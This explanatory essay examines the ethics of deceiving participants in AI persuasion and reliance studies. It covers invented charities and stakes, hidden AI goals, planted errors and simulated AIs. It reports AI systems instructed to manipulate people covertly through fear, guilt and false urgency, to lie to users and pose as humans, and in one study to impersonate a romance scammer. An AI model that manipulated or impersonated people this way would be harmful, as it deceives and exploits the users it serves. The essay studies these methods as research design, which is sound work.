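# The ethics of deceiving participants in AI persuasion and reliance evaluations

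## What are persuasion and reliance evaluations, and what can they deceive people about?

A persuasion evaluation tests how much an AI system changes what human participants believe or do. A reliance evaluation tests how far participants follow an AI system's advice, especially when the advice is wrong. Psychologists have run experiments on persuasion and advice-taking for decades, mostly with people as the persuaders and advisers. In the newer tests, a paid participant usually chats for a few minutes with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

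In a basic persuasion evaluation, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, talk with an AI system instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. Researchers compare the change with that of a control group, which chats about something neutral or reads fixed information. Many evaluators also offer a choice at the end, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus, because opinions are a poor guide to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no correlation between the AI's effects on opinions and on actions, and the versions that moved opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition.

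In a reliance evaluation, participants answer a question, receive advice from an AI, and can then revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Counting how often people agree with the AI is therefore not enough on its own, because someone who follows all advice does well as long as the AI is right. To measure over-reliance, an evaluator needs cases in which they know the AI is wrong, and the easiest way to get such cases is to set them up deliberately.

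Developers, governments and universities all run such tests. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Their methods were also used to produce the manipulation results in the company's published safety documentation for its Gemini 3 Pro model. Research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has involved nearly 100,000 participants, according to Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. University groups tend to use smaller samples. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recruited 140 psychology students for the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* European law prohibits some manipulative uses of AI, which gives developers another reason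 to test.

Automated tests are cheaper than tests with human participants. A benchmark feeds a model set prompts and scores the replies, and in some benchmarks a second model plays the user. This can show how often a model resorts to guilt or fear, but not whether anyone changed their mind. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person's view actually moves, and their results support this. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when it only had a hidden goal. Yet the two versions often moved participants about equally, so a developer who had only counted cues would have expected a difference that mostly did not appear. Simulated users distorted even the count, since cue rates were higher in conversations with them than with real people. These are reasons to test with people, but they don't settle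 whether evaluators also have to mislead them.

### An ordinary session

Before recruiting anyone, researchers submit their plan to an ethics committee that reviews research on people. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). Universities have their own committees, Google DeepMind has an internal one chaired by independent academics, and the UK AI Security Institute has a Research Assurance Board.

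Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran a broadly typical session with 14,779 adults in the UK. A participant finds the study on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earns about £12 an hour. She first reads a consent form. Informed consent means agreeing to take part after being told what a reasonable person would want to know: roughly, what she will do, how long it takes, what the risks are and what happens to her data. She then answers some questions about herself and rates her support for a petition and for the organisation behind it.

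Software randomly assigns her to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one on a subject such as recycling. The conversation runs for two to ten turns and takes about seven minutes. In the persuasive version, the AI is instructed to get her to sign the petition without revealing this aim. Afterwards, she rates the petition and the organisation again. She can then sign the petition with her name and email address, and direct some money to the organisation or to a different charity. In this study, the petitions and the money were real.

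After the study, researchers debrief participants by telling them what was false or hidden, and why. A debriefing can be a paragraph on a screen, but at Google DeepMind it consisted of a video, a text and a compulsory comprehension quiz. A corrective debriefing also rebuts the specific false claims that a participant heard.

A reliance evaluation differs from a persuasion evaluation mainly in its middle stage. Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and state their confidence in each answer, then discuss five of the questions with an adviser and answer those five again.

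A researcher can mislead the participant at almost any point in this sequence, from the advertisement to the wording of the final choice.

### Deception, withholding and the cases in between

*Lying, deception, and related concepts*, a philosophical guide to these terms, roughly defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. In research, this means intentionally causing a participant to believe something false about the study, through a false statement or a staged appearance. Researchers withhold information when they leave out a fact about the study without saying anything false. Every study withholds some information, even if it is only the hypothesis.

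*Deception in Experiments* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2008), a review of the psychological evidence, found that psychologists and economists count intentional misinformation as deception, and that most do not count silence about hypotheses or about the other versions of the experiment. The word is sometimes used more broadly. The debriefing text in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how people react when an AI declines a question, said that deception in research "often means withholding or misrepresenting information". Three kinds of case are hard to classify.

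A description can be literally true and still deceive. Suppose a consent form says that participants will chat with "a partner who has discussed this topic many times before", and the partner is a chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes the most widely accepted definition of a lie, which is a statement that the speaker does not believe and wants someone else to believe. The researcher has not lied by that definition, because they believe every word of the form. But they chose the phrase so that readers would picture a human being. The philosopher Joseph Ellin's list of ways to deceive, reproduced on the web page *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, begins with true but misleading statements. That seems right. Wording that a researcher chooses for the false impression it leaves is a staged appearance, even if every sentence is true.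 A plain "you will chat with a partner" is different, provided that nothing else on the screen suggests a human.

Silence is harder to classify, because participants make assumptions about what they haven't been told. Hertwig and Ortmann call these default assumptions. A participant will suppose, for example, that an experiment begins only when the experimenter announces it, and that nobody is studying the small talk at the door. Researchers who have counted deceptive studies disagree about whether to include those that violate such assumptions. The same problem arises in AI evaluations, because people generally assume that an assistant is trying to inform them. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant had instructions to argue that experts had exaggerated a risk, without openly contradicting them. The researchers never told participants about these instructions, even afterwards,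 and described this as "deception by omission". Under the definition above, researchers who only stay silent are withholding information, but if they present the system as a neutral adviser while knowing that it isn't one, they have staged an appearance and are deceiving participants. Withholding may still wrong participants as much as a false statement would, if the researchers are counting on them to misread the silence.

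Whether a design choice is deceptive also depends on the researchers' intention. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) withheld from participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and it could be either. In one condition, they also slowed the AI to human typing speed and cut its messages to human length, to test whether its advantage came from how much text it could produce. Participants then rated the AI as more human-like. Any false belief that resulted was a by-product of this test. The delay would have been deceptive if the researchers had added it to make people think the AI was a person.

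Hertwig and Ortmann suggest another way to decide what counts as deception, which is to debrief participants fully and then ask whether they feel the researchers misled them. They knew of nobody who had tried it. The answers would help in cases where people dispute whether withholding information is deceptive, but they would come only after the study, and an ethics committee has to decide before it starts.

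A false cover story is usually the simplest case. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* were told that their job was to judge the accuracy of AI-generated content, but the researchers wanted to study their reactions to refusals. This was deception rather than withholding because the researchers gave a different purpose instead of leaving the purpose unstated. Good cover stories are partly true, however. If participants really do rate accuracy and the researchers really do keep the ratings, a cover story can mislead without a single false sentence, by presenting a minor task as the reason for the study. Cover stories are also the most common form of deception in at least one part of psychology. When Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed the 2002 issues of a leading social psychology journal, they found false information about the main purpose in 55 of the 63 studies that used deception.

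### Five things a participant can be misled about

Partner identity is whether the participant is talking to an AI or a human. For example, a screen might tell the participant, "You have been matched with Daniel, another participant," when Daniel is a chatbot. A study might also have a person type replies while posing as an AI.

The stakes are the consequences of the participant's choice. False stakes are consequences, such as a donation, a petition or an investment, that researchers present as real but that do not exist. For example, a participant might give £2 of her bonus to a clean-rivers charity that the researchers made up. Akbulut and colleagues invented non-profit organisations, while the British petition study used existing ones.

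Researchers can deceive participants about the purpose of the study or about the AI's goal in the conversation. They can describe the study's subject honestly and still conceal the AI's goal. For example, a volunteer who signs up to "try out a travel assistant" might not learn that it has been instructed to steer her towards one airline. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants knew that they were talking to an AI and had read that the researchers would not describe every detail up front, but they learned of the AI's hidden incentive only later.

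Researchers can also mislead people about whether a working AI exists or how good it is. For example, a participant might read that "our medical AI is right 95% of the time", when the researchers wrote all of its answers themselves and made half of them wrong. This hypothetical study combines two common devices. A simulated AI is output that experimenters write or fix in advance and present as coming from a working system. A planted error is wrong AI advice that experimenters insert to see whether participants follow it. In milder deceptions, researchers change only how they describe the system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), some participants read a description of a model that did not match the one they used, and in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), researchers misled people about AI support they were supposedly receiving.

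Finally, participants can be deceived about whether what the AI says is true. For example, a chatbot might tell a participant that a new bus lane doubled the number of accidents in Bristol, when no such figure exists. If she believes it, she has a false belief about the world rather than about the study, and she might repeat it to her neighbours or let it influence her vote.

One study can mislead people on several of these points. The deceptive studies in Hertwig and Ortmann's sample used an average of two to three methods each.

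### The researcher's lie and the AI's falsehood

The bus-lane figure differs from the other four examples in who is answerable for it and what the participant agreed to. The researchers write the advertisement, consent form, instructions and on-screen labels, and the participant relies on these to decide whether to take part. The AI's messages are part of what she decides to expose herself to. To find out whether a model can mislead people, an evaluator has to let it try, and can tell participants so in advance. Costello and colleagues (2026) did roughly that in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Their consent statement disclosed that information in the study might not be accurate, they did not conceal that the partner was an AI, and they gave a corrective debriefing to everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy.

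Consent to deception covers only the domain it names, so a person who has agreed to hear some falsehoods may still have grounds to complain about others, whoever they come from. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, gives the example of poker. Players give up their claim to the truth about one another's cards, so bluffing is not dishonest. Hiding an extra card up a sleeve is dishonest, because players have not agreed to be deceived about that. Similarly, a participant who accepts that a chatbot may invent statistics has not agreed to be deceived about whether the charity exists.

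A further reason is that the warning "The AI may say things that are untrue" helps a participant only if she can trust the page it appears on. If the researchers have falsified that page too, she no longer knows what she agreed to, and this weakens all of her consent, including her consent to the AI's falsehoods. Even an honest warning does little to help her spot a particular false claim. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Researchers therefore have reason to rebut specific false claims afterwards.

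The two kinds of falsehood can overlap. A planted error appears to come from the AI, but a researcher wrote it, and any accompanying claim about the system's accuracy is also the researcher's. Similarly, if researchers instruct a model to introduce itself as a retired teacher from Leeds, they are making a false statement about the study, even though it appears in the chat window. A warning that the AI might get its facts wrong would not cover it. If the model makes the same claim without being instructed to, the researchers have not deceived anyone, but they should correct it once they read the transcript.

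## What do persuasion evaluations hide from participants, and why?

Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation misled participants about the stakes, the study's purpose and the AI's goal, all in a single session. Akbulut and colleagues describe each deception in enough detail for readers to judge what it was for. They define manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting a fact, instead of giving them evidence to weigh. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's announcement of the results, describes the method as simulated misuse.

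### Inside the Google DeepMind study

All participants rated their position on a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated their position again. About a third of them learned from information cards, and the rest from a chat of at least five exchanges with the AI. In both versions of the chat, the AI's covert goal was to win the participant over to one option. The AI had instructions in one version not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation, and in the other to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

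The researchers deceived the control group too. They chose cards that favoured one option and gave them a false origin. The policy cards supposedly summarised top Google search results, the finance cards looked like the views of market analysts, and the health cards carried reviews from a fictional focus group.

In the public policy version, the topic was a real proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. The researchers led participants to believe that local non-profits were partners in the experiment. They asked each participant whether she would anonymously sign a petition that matched her final view, and whether she would donate part of a guaranteed £3 bonus to an organisation that shared it. A British opponent of facial recognition could give to the Digital Liberties Coalition, and a supporter could give to the Public Safety & Innovation Foundation, both of which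 the researchers had invented. The researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window during the study, to stop them from looking the organisations up.

In the finance version, participants read that they were beta testing an AI-driven investment platform. They divided a hypothetical £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, both fictional, and divided it again after talking to the AI or reading the cards. The platform then locked in their choice and gave them an extra £1 to keep or invest in the strategy they had just chosen. They were told that a "Historical Market Replay" would test the strategy against past markets, but no replay ever ran. The replay would supposedly double the £1 if the strategy gained more than 5%, halve it if the strategy lost more than 5%, and otherwise leave it unchanged. Participants had to pass a quiz on these payouts, including what they would earn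 if the replay showed a 14% gain.

Participants in the health version were also told they were beta testing a platform, this time for health. They picked a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two made-up supplements, one stronger but riskier than the other. One sleeping tablet, for example, supposedly worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning. Participants could then give up some or all of their bonus for a trial lasting three to seven days.

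The researchers limited what the AI could do to people. They also ran conversations with simulated participants, partly so they could give the AI more adversarial instructions than they considered acceptable with real ones.

### What the study found

The percentages below are calculated from the counts Akbulut and colleagues published. "Changed sides" covers only people who started out against the option the AI or the cards favoured.

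| Version and outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance, where both versions changed more minds and attracted more money than the cards did. On policy, both versions changed minds and increased petition signing, but the small rise in donations could have been due to chance. In health, only the AI with instructions to manipulate changed people's preferences more than the cards did, and neither version had a detectable effect on spending. The AI with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing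 preferences.

One of the fictions may have caused part of this pattern. The health cards were unusually persuasive, and the researchers suggest that participants may have found focus-group reviews more appealing than analysts' views or search results. If so, the AI looked weak in health partly because it was compared with invented testimonials. Misstating the origin of the control material deceives participants and may also distort the results, because every effect in the study is measured against the cards.

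Results also differed by country. Participants in India were more willing than those in Britain and the United States to part with money in the policy and health versions, although the intervention strengthened their existing views less often. Any harm from the false stakes was therefore not spread evenly across participants.

### Did participants get their money back?

Across the three versions, 2,752 of the 10,101 participants donated, invested or gave up bonus money. Of these, 1,930 invested in the replay that never ran, 496 donated to an invented non-profit, and 326 paid for a supplement that did not exist.

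Akbulut and colleagues do not report whether these people got the money back, and King does not mention it either. The debriefing did disclose that no investment or replay had taken place. The donations cannot have reached the non-profits, so participants either received their full bonus in the end or lost part of a payment that the researchers had called guaranteed. It is unclear what a fair payment to the investors would be, since a real replay could have left them with anything from 50p to £2.

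The sums are small, but the kind of deception depends on whether the researchers repaid them. The published methods leave this unclear, though one sentence would have settled it. If the researchers paid everyone in full, the choice only seemed to cost participants money, but if they did not, some participants lost money for nothing because they believed the researchers' false statement.

### Were the fictions necessary?

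The main argument for putting money at stake is that opinions predict actions poorly. Economists call a task incentive-compatible when participants have a material reason to act on what they really want, and Akbulut and colleagues describe their own design this way. If participants had known that the donation was imaginary, the study would have measured only what they said they would give.

This is a good argument for stakes that participants believe in, but it doesn't show that the stakes have to be false. Real stakes would serve the same purpose, and the British petition study in the previous section used real organisations and real money. The researchers also argue that causing real harm in an experiment on people is indefensible. That argument applies differently to each of the fictions.

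The argument is strongest for the supplements, because a researcher should not use a manipulative AI to talk people into taking a real pill with real side effects. Without the fictional products, the study could not have measured whether people would pay for a supplement the AI recommended. It could still have measured which supplement they preferred by giving them a choice they knew was hypothetical. The AI had no detectable effect on spending in health, so the false offer produced little beyond a null result, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

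The case for inventing non-profits is weaker. Real donations would have sent money to lobbying groups because an AI had manipulated the donors, which some people would object to. Invented organisations also have no reputation to affect the result, and one can be written for each side of every policy. But the researchers could have used real charities with uncontroversial aims, or told donors afterwards how the AI had influenced them and offered to cancel the gift. The browser ban was necessary only because the organisations were fake, and it made the study less realistic because people can normally look up a charity they doubt.

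The replay is the hardest fiction to justify because it saved some money and programming but wasn't needed to measure anything. The researchers could have picked two real funds, run each participant's strategy on historical prices and paid out as promised. This would have cost at most roughly another £1 for each person who invested. The researchers could still have measured whether people would back their new strategy with money, and participants would have risked no more than the small loss they had already accepted.

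The beta-test story had a different purpose. Researchers commonly use cover stories because people who know what an experiment is about may change their behaviour. Someone who has read "we are testing whether an AI can manipulate you" may resist the AI, or may go along with it to be helpful. Either way, the difference between her two ratings would no longer measure the AI's effect on an unsuspecting user. If this worry is sound, a frank title would spoil every measure of belief and behaviour in the study. It would affect the count of manipulative tactics much less, because that count depends on the AI's messages.

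Fictions also protect participants less as the topics become more serious. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs. An imaginary supplement cannot hurt anyone, but a personal belief has no imaginary substitute, so if the AI shifts it, the effect on the participant is real. The existing study had this problem in its policy version, where the charities were fictional but the participants' opinions on policing or healthcare were real. Google DeepMind has also published all the materials needed to run such studies, so other evaluators can now adopt the same fictions without working out which ones they need.

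### Partners who were not people

The participants at Google DeepMind at least knew they were talking to an AI. Other evaluators have hidden this as well. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message they received, to see when in a conversation their minds changed. In all the conversations analysed, the persuader was OpenAI's GPT-5, which always argued against the side the participant leaned towards.

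The instructions on the participant's screen began, "You are going to have a conversation with another participant". This was a false statement about the partner's identity. The ethics statement is consistent with this account, since it reports that the researchers disclosed the AI after the experiment. However, an appendix reports that participants were told they would talk with "an AI system". The instructions to GPT-5 also describe the participant as knowing that her partner is "an assistant", and as having signed a waiver acknowledging that she might be deceived. The ethics statement mentions informed consent and a warning about contentious content, but no waiver.

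Perhaps a consent form mentioned an AI and the next screen contradicted it. The researchers may also have included the waiver to make the model more willing to lie, since the same instructions allow it to lie directly to the user. The on-screen text deserves the most weight because it reproduces what participants read just before the conversation. Readers of the paper still cannot establish what participants believed about their partner, which makes the results harder to interpret and the ethics harder to judge.

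The uncertainty matters most for the 106 conversations about participants' own lives. These participants supplied a real decision they found morally or emotionally weighty, and the software turned it into a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." GPT-5 then tried to change their minds, under instructions to reply briefly, "as a person would". People may reasonably give more weight to advice on such a decision when they think it comes from someone who has held a job.

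Conversations in all three persuasive settings (standard topics, personal decisions and spoken dialogue) changed opinions more than control conversations about unrelated subjects did, although the control group had only nine people. In a separate group of 84, about half barely changed their opinions. The others shifted considerably early on, then moved partway back toward their original views.

Moore and colleagues could have taken all of these measurements without labeling GPT-5 as human. They were not comparing it with human persuaders, and they give no reason for calling it a participant. Their platform has matching instructions for human persuaders, so the wording may have come from a template for conversations between two people. With an honest label, the results would have described persuasion of people who knew they were talking to an AI, as most AI users do.

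Researchers have a much better reason to hide whether a participant's partner is a human or an AI when they are comparing the two. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader succeeds by revealing some facts about the proposals and withholding others. Some persuaders saw on screen what the target knew and valued, while the rest had to find this out by asking.

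OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out the preferences of a strictly rational computer program, while human persuaders did moderately well. But o3 outperformed the human persuaders when the targets were people, whether they were playing an assigned role or acting on their own values. Its lead was statistically significant when it could see what the target knew and valued. The researchers conclude that an AI can persuade people through rhetoric, without working out what is in their minds.

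If targets in such an experiment knew which persuaders were machines, o3 might win more often because its arguments were better or because people trusted an AI to know the facts. Researchers could not separate the two explanations, so they could not compare persuasive skill. The comparison therefore requires that targets not know who is human, which researchers can achieve by saying nothing about it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues withheld partner identity in their contest between an AI and expert human persuaders. The persuader's screen in the policy game had a panel headed "What the other player knows", and "player" can mean either a person or a program. The phrase "another participant" suggests a person, which is more than the comparison needs.

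Disclosing the AI is harder when an evaluation tests its ability to impersonate a human. In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal spends weeks building an emotional relationship online and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether an AI could take the criminal's role by "masquerading as a human". It compared an AI partner with human ones over seven days of conversation with volunteers. Volunteers trusted the AI significantly more, and task compliance was 46% with the AI and 18% with the humans.

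The researchers describe their participants as "blinded" to the arrangement. Blinding can mean only withholding information, as when a patient in a drug trial knows that she may be getting a placebo. But here an AI posed as a human for a week, which is deception regardless of what the consent form left out. There was a strong reason for it: if participants knew they were talking to an AI, the study couldn't test whether it passes for a person, and the trust scores and compliance rates wouldn't reflect the conditions of the scam. Telling volunteers that any partner might be an AI would preserve part of the test, but it would measure how well the AI fools people who are on their guard, and victims of these scams usually aren't.

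The study's week-long length makes it informative, but it also makes the deception more serious. A seven-minute chat with a supposed stranger has little lasting effect, whereas these volunteers had time to grow attached to someone who wasn't there. They had at least volunteered for a study, unlike the Reddit users who argued with AI accounts that researchers were secretly running.

### A hidden goal

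Evaluators can also tell participants that their partner is an AI and conceal only its goal, as in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. The argument for concealing the goal is realism, since a travel assistant that earns commission from one airline might not tell its users. If an evaluator discloses the commission, participants can discount the advice, and the evaluator measures how their beliefs change under a known incentive instead of a hidden one. Unlike the invented market replay, this concealment has no easy substitute, because the danger under study is that users don't know about the incentive.

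Concealing the AI's goal works only if participants don't notice the goal, and Akbulut and colleagues collected some evidence on whether they did. After the conversation, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the AI had been balanced and objective, and whether its main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. Average ratings in policy and finance were about 3.5 to 3.8, so people leaned towards agreeing, although the AI had argued for one side throughout. Participants were more suspicious in health, where the averages were between 2.5 and 3.0 and the AI had the least influence. This fits the idea that concealment matters, but participants also found the health AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive, and either could explain its weaker influence.

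A better test would compare the covert AI with one that has no goal, or with one whose goal participants know. The Google DeepMind study made neither comparison with human participants. Its comparison group read cards, so the measured effect combines the hidden goal with the other differences between a conversation and a card, such as being able to ask questions. The researchers suggest that the chance to explore technical details may partly explain the large effects in finance. They also tested an AI instructed only to help the user decide, but only on simulated participants. The study therefore shows that an AI with a covert goal can change minds and spending, but not how much of that influence depended on keeping the goal secret.

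## What do reliance evaluations hide from participants, and why?

Reliance evaluators have to hide when the AI is wrong. This is narrower than what persuasion evaluators often hide, which is what the AI is trying to do. If a reliance evaluator tells a radiologist that the software is wrong about a particular scan, she will ignore the software, and the evaluator won't learn whether she would have noticed the mistake herself. The evaluator can still tell her that the software makes mistakes, and even how many, because she would still have to find them. Examiners withhold answers for the same reason, and people don't consider that deceptive.

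Many reliance evaluators have hidden major facts from participants, including that the AI did not exist or was far less accurate than they had claimed.

### Counting reliance

Evaluators measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that participants follow, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that gives the correct answer to 80 of them.

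| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 10% |
| Correct final answers | 82 | 82 |

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. Ana and Ben therefore each get 82 answers right. Ana gets 76 by following right advice and 6 by rejecting wrong advice, while Ben gets 64 and 18. If the AI became right only half the time and they kept their habits, Ana would get about 63 right and Ben 85. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice about market listings, calls following right advice "correct adherence", following wrong advice "detrimental adherence", rejecting right advice "detrimental override" and rejecting wrong advice "corrective override".

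A participant who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so evaluators also need to know what people do without the AI. They can compare participants with an unaided group, or ask for an answer before showing the advice.

Evaluators cannot just ask people how much they trust the AI. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The researchers contrast this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall. Over-reliance in one profession is therefore a poor predictor of over-reliance in another, so evaluators have to keep exposing new groups to wrong advice.

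### Waiting for real mistakes

Reliance evaluations deceive participants least when the wrong advice comes from an AI's own mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries this way, without planting any errors. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers from CORA, a system that finds and cites medical texts, and could revise their own. The study invitations did not disclose that some of CORA's answers and citations were wrong, but this only withheld information, and most physicians know that language models make mistakes.

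CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers had much less evidence about over-reliance, because the physician started with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one in only 48 of the 736 decisions. Physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of those 48 cases, or 35%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 49%. The most worrying result comes from just 23 cases in which physicians thought that a citation supported CORA's wrong answer. They abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of them. Chanda and colleagues call these estimates imprecise and recommend experiments that deliberately vary whether the advice is correct.

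This problem will get worse as AI improves. If a tool is right 98% of the time, nearly three quarters of physicians who use it to answer 16 questions will never see it make a mistake. An evaluator would need many physicians or a way to show them more mistakes.

An evaluator can save a real model's answers and reuse them. In part of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), everyone who asked the AI about a question saw a saved answer from Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers did this to avoid delays and failed queries, but an evaluator could also pick out the model's worst saved answers, which would be genuine but make the model look less reliable than it is.

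### Planting them

In a summer 2025 study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences and several Pakistani hospitals gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

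Doctors offered unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Viewing the AI's advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Planting errors gave the researchers a clear result with fewer participants than Chanda and colleagues had. But the result is a difference in scores, so it doesn't directly measure how often doctors followed wrong advice.

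According to one of the trial's public registrations, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers put the cases in random order so that doctors would not detect a pattern, and they made the errors subtle but clinically significant, and such that trained doctors should be able to identify them. The errors had to be identifiable because a doctor who follows an error nobody could have spotted has only trusted a tool that is usually right, and the evaluator has no reason to call this over-reliance.

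Another registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), publicly disclosed that some recommendations would contain deliberate errors, but it lists the number of flawed cases in a field marked "Hidden". A doctor who looked up the trial beforehand could have learned about the errors. Neither registration specifies what the researchers told the doctors.

Researchers can give participants a general warning without ruining such a test. Jones and colleagues disclosed on their consent form that the study involved some deception, and told participants in the instructions that the adviser "may not always be correct". Even so, participants who got no feedback on their answers were persuaded 48% of the time by an AI that had been consistently wrong, compared with 38% for one that had been consistently right. Feedback made people more selective, but in the first experiment the consistently wrong AI still persuaded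 61% of participants in the final conversation.

### When the AI did not exist

Before language models made it easy to put a working AI in front of participants, researchers often simulated one. In the most elaborate example, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues staged a fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. They did not know the study's real purpose, or that a hidden researcher was controlling the robot. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles.

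The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards a back exit instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier.

The deception was meant to make the emergency realistic, and there is some evidence that realism mattered. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But following the robot was not clearly an error, since the back exit was still an exit. The volunteers had also come to a university for a study about robots, and may have assumed that its organisers would not let a robot lead them into a fire. The follow-up tests provide better evidence of overtrust, because some people still obeyed when the robot directed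 them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, simulated an AI instead of training a model because they wanted "control over the type and prevalence of error". Their participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. The researchers decided in advance that the supposed AI would identify the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate one.

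The researchers really had ranked the replacements, by calculating how many carbohydrates each would save and how many flavour molecules it shared with the original. Only the image recognition was fake, so the message "AI is processing the image", which some participants saw for 30 seconds, was false. The delay was meant to make them think before they saw the suggestion, and a plain countdown would have given them the same time.

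Evaluators value this control because it lets them compare designs on the same wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion with a simple explanation followed it 64% of the time in choosing which ingredient to remove, and picked the right one only 8% of the time. People without any AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions. Designs that made participants think first, such as the delay, reduced over-reliance to 48%. But because the researchers chose the errors themselves, they were guessing at how a real image-recognition system would fail.

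Researchers have simulated AI for professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a newly developed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

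The drop among experts is hard to dismiss, since they had the training to disagree with the system. But the ten correct suggestions were included to persuade the radiologists that the system was reliable, and they had much the same effect as a false statement about its accuracy.

### The participant who was told "85% accurate"

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues told participants that an AI was more accurate than it was. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, using details such as absences and past failures. The AI was real, a simple statistical model. The researchers said it was 85% accurate and chose the 15 practice questions to match that figure, but its accuracy was 70.8% on its training data and 66.5% on new data.

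In the 36 questions that followed, the researchers flipped eight correct predictions. They could not flip many more, because participants who saw too many apparent mistakes might stop trusting the AI. The advice participants saw on these questions was right only 58.3% of the time.

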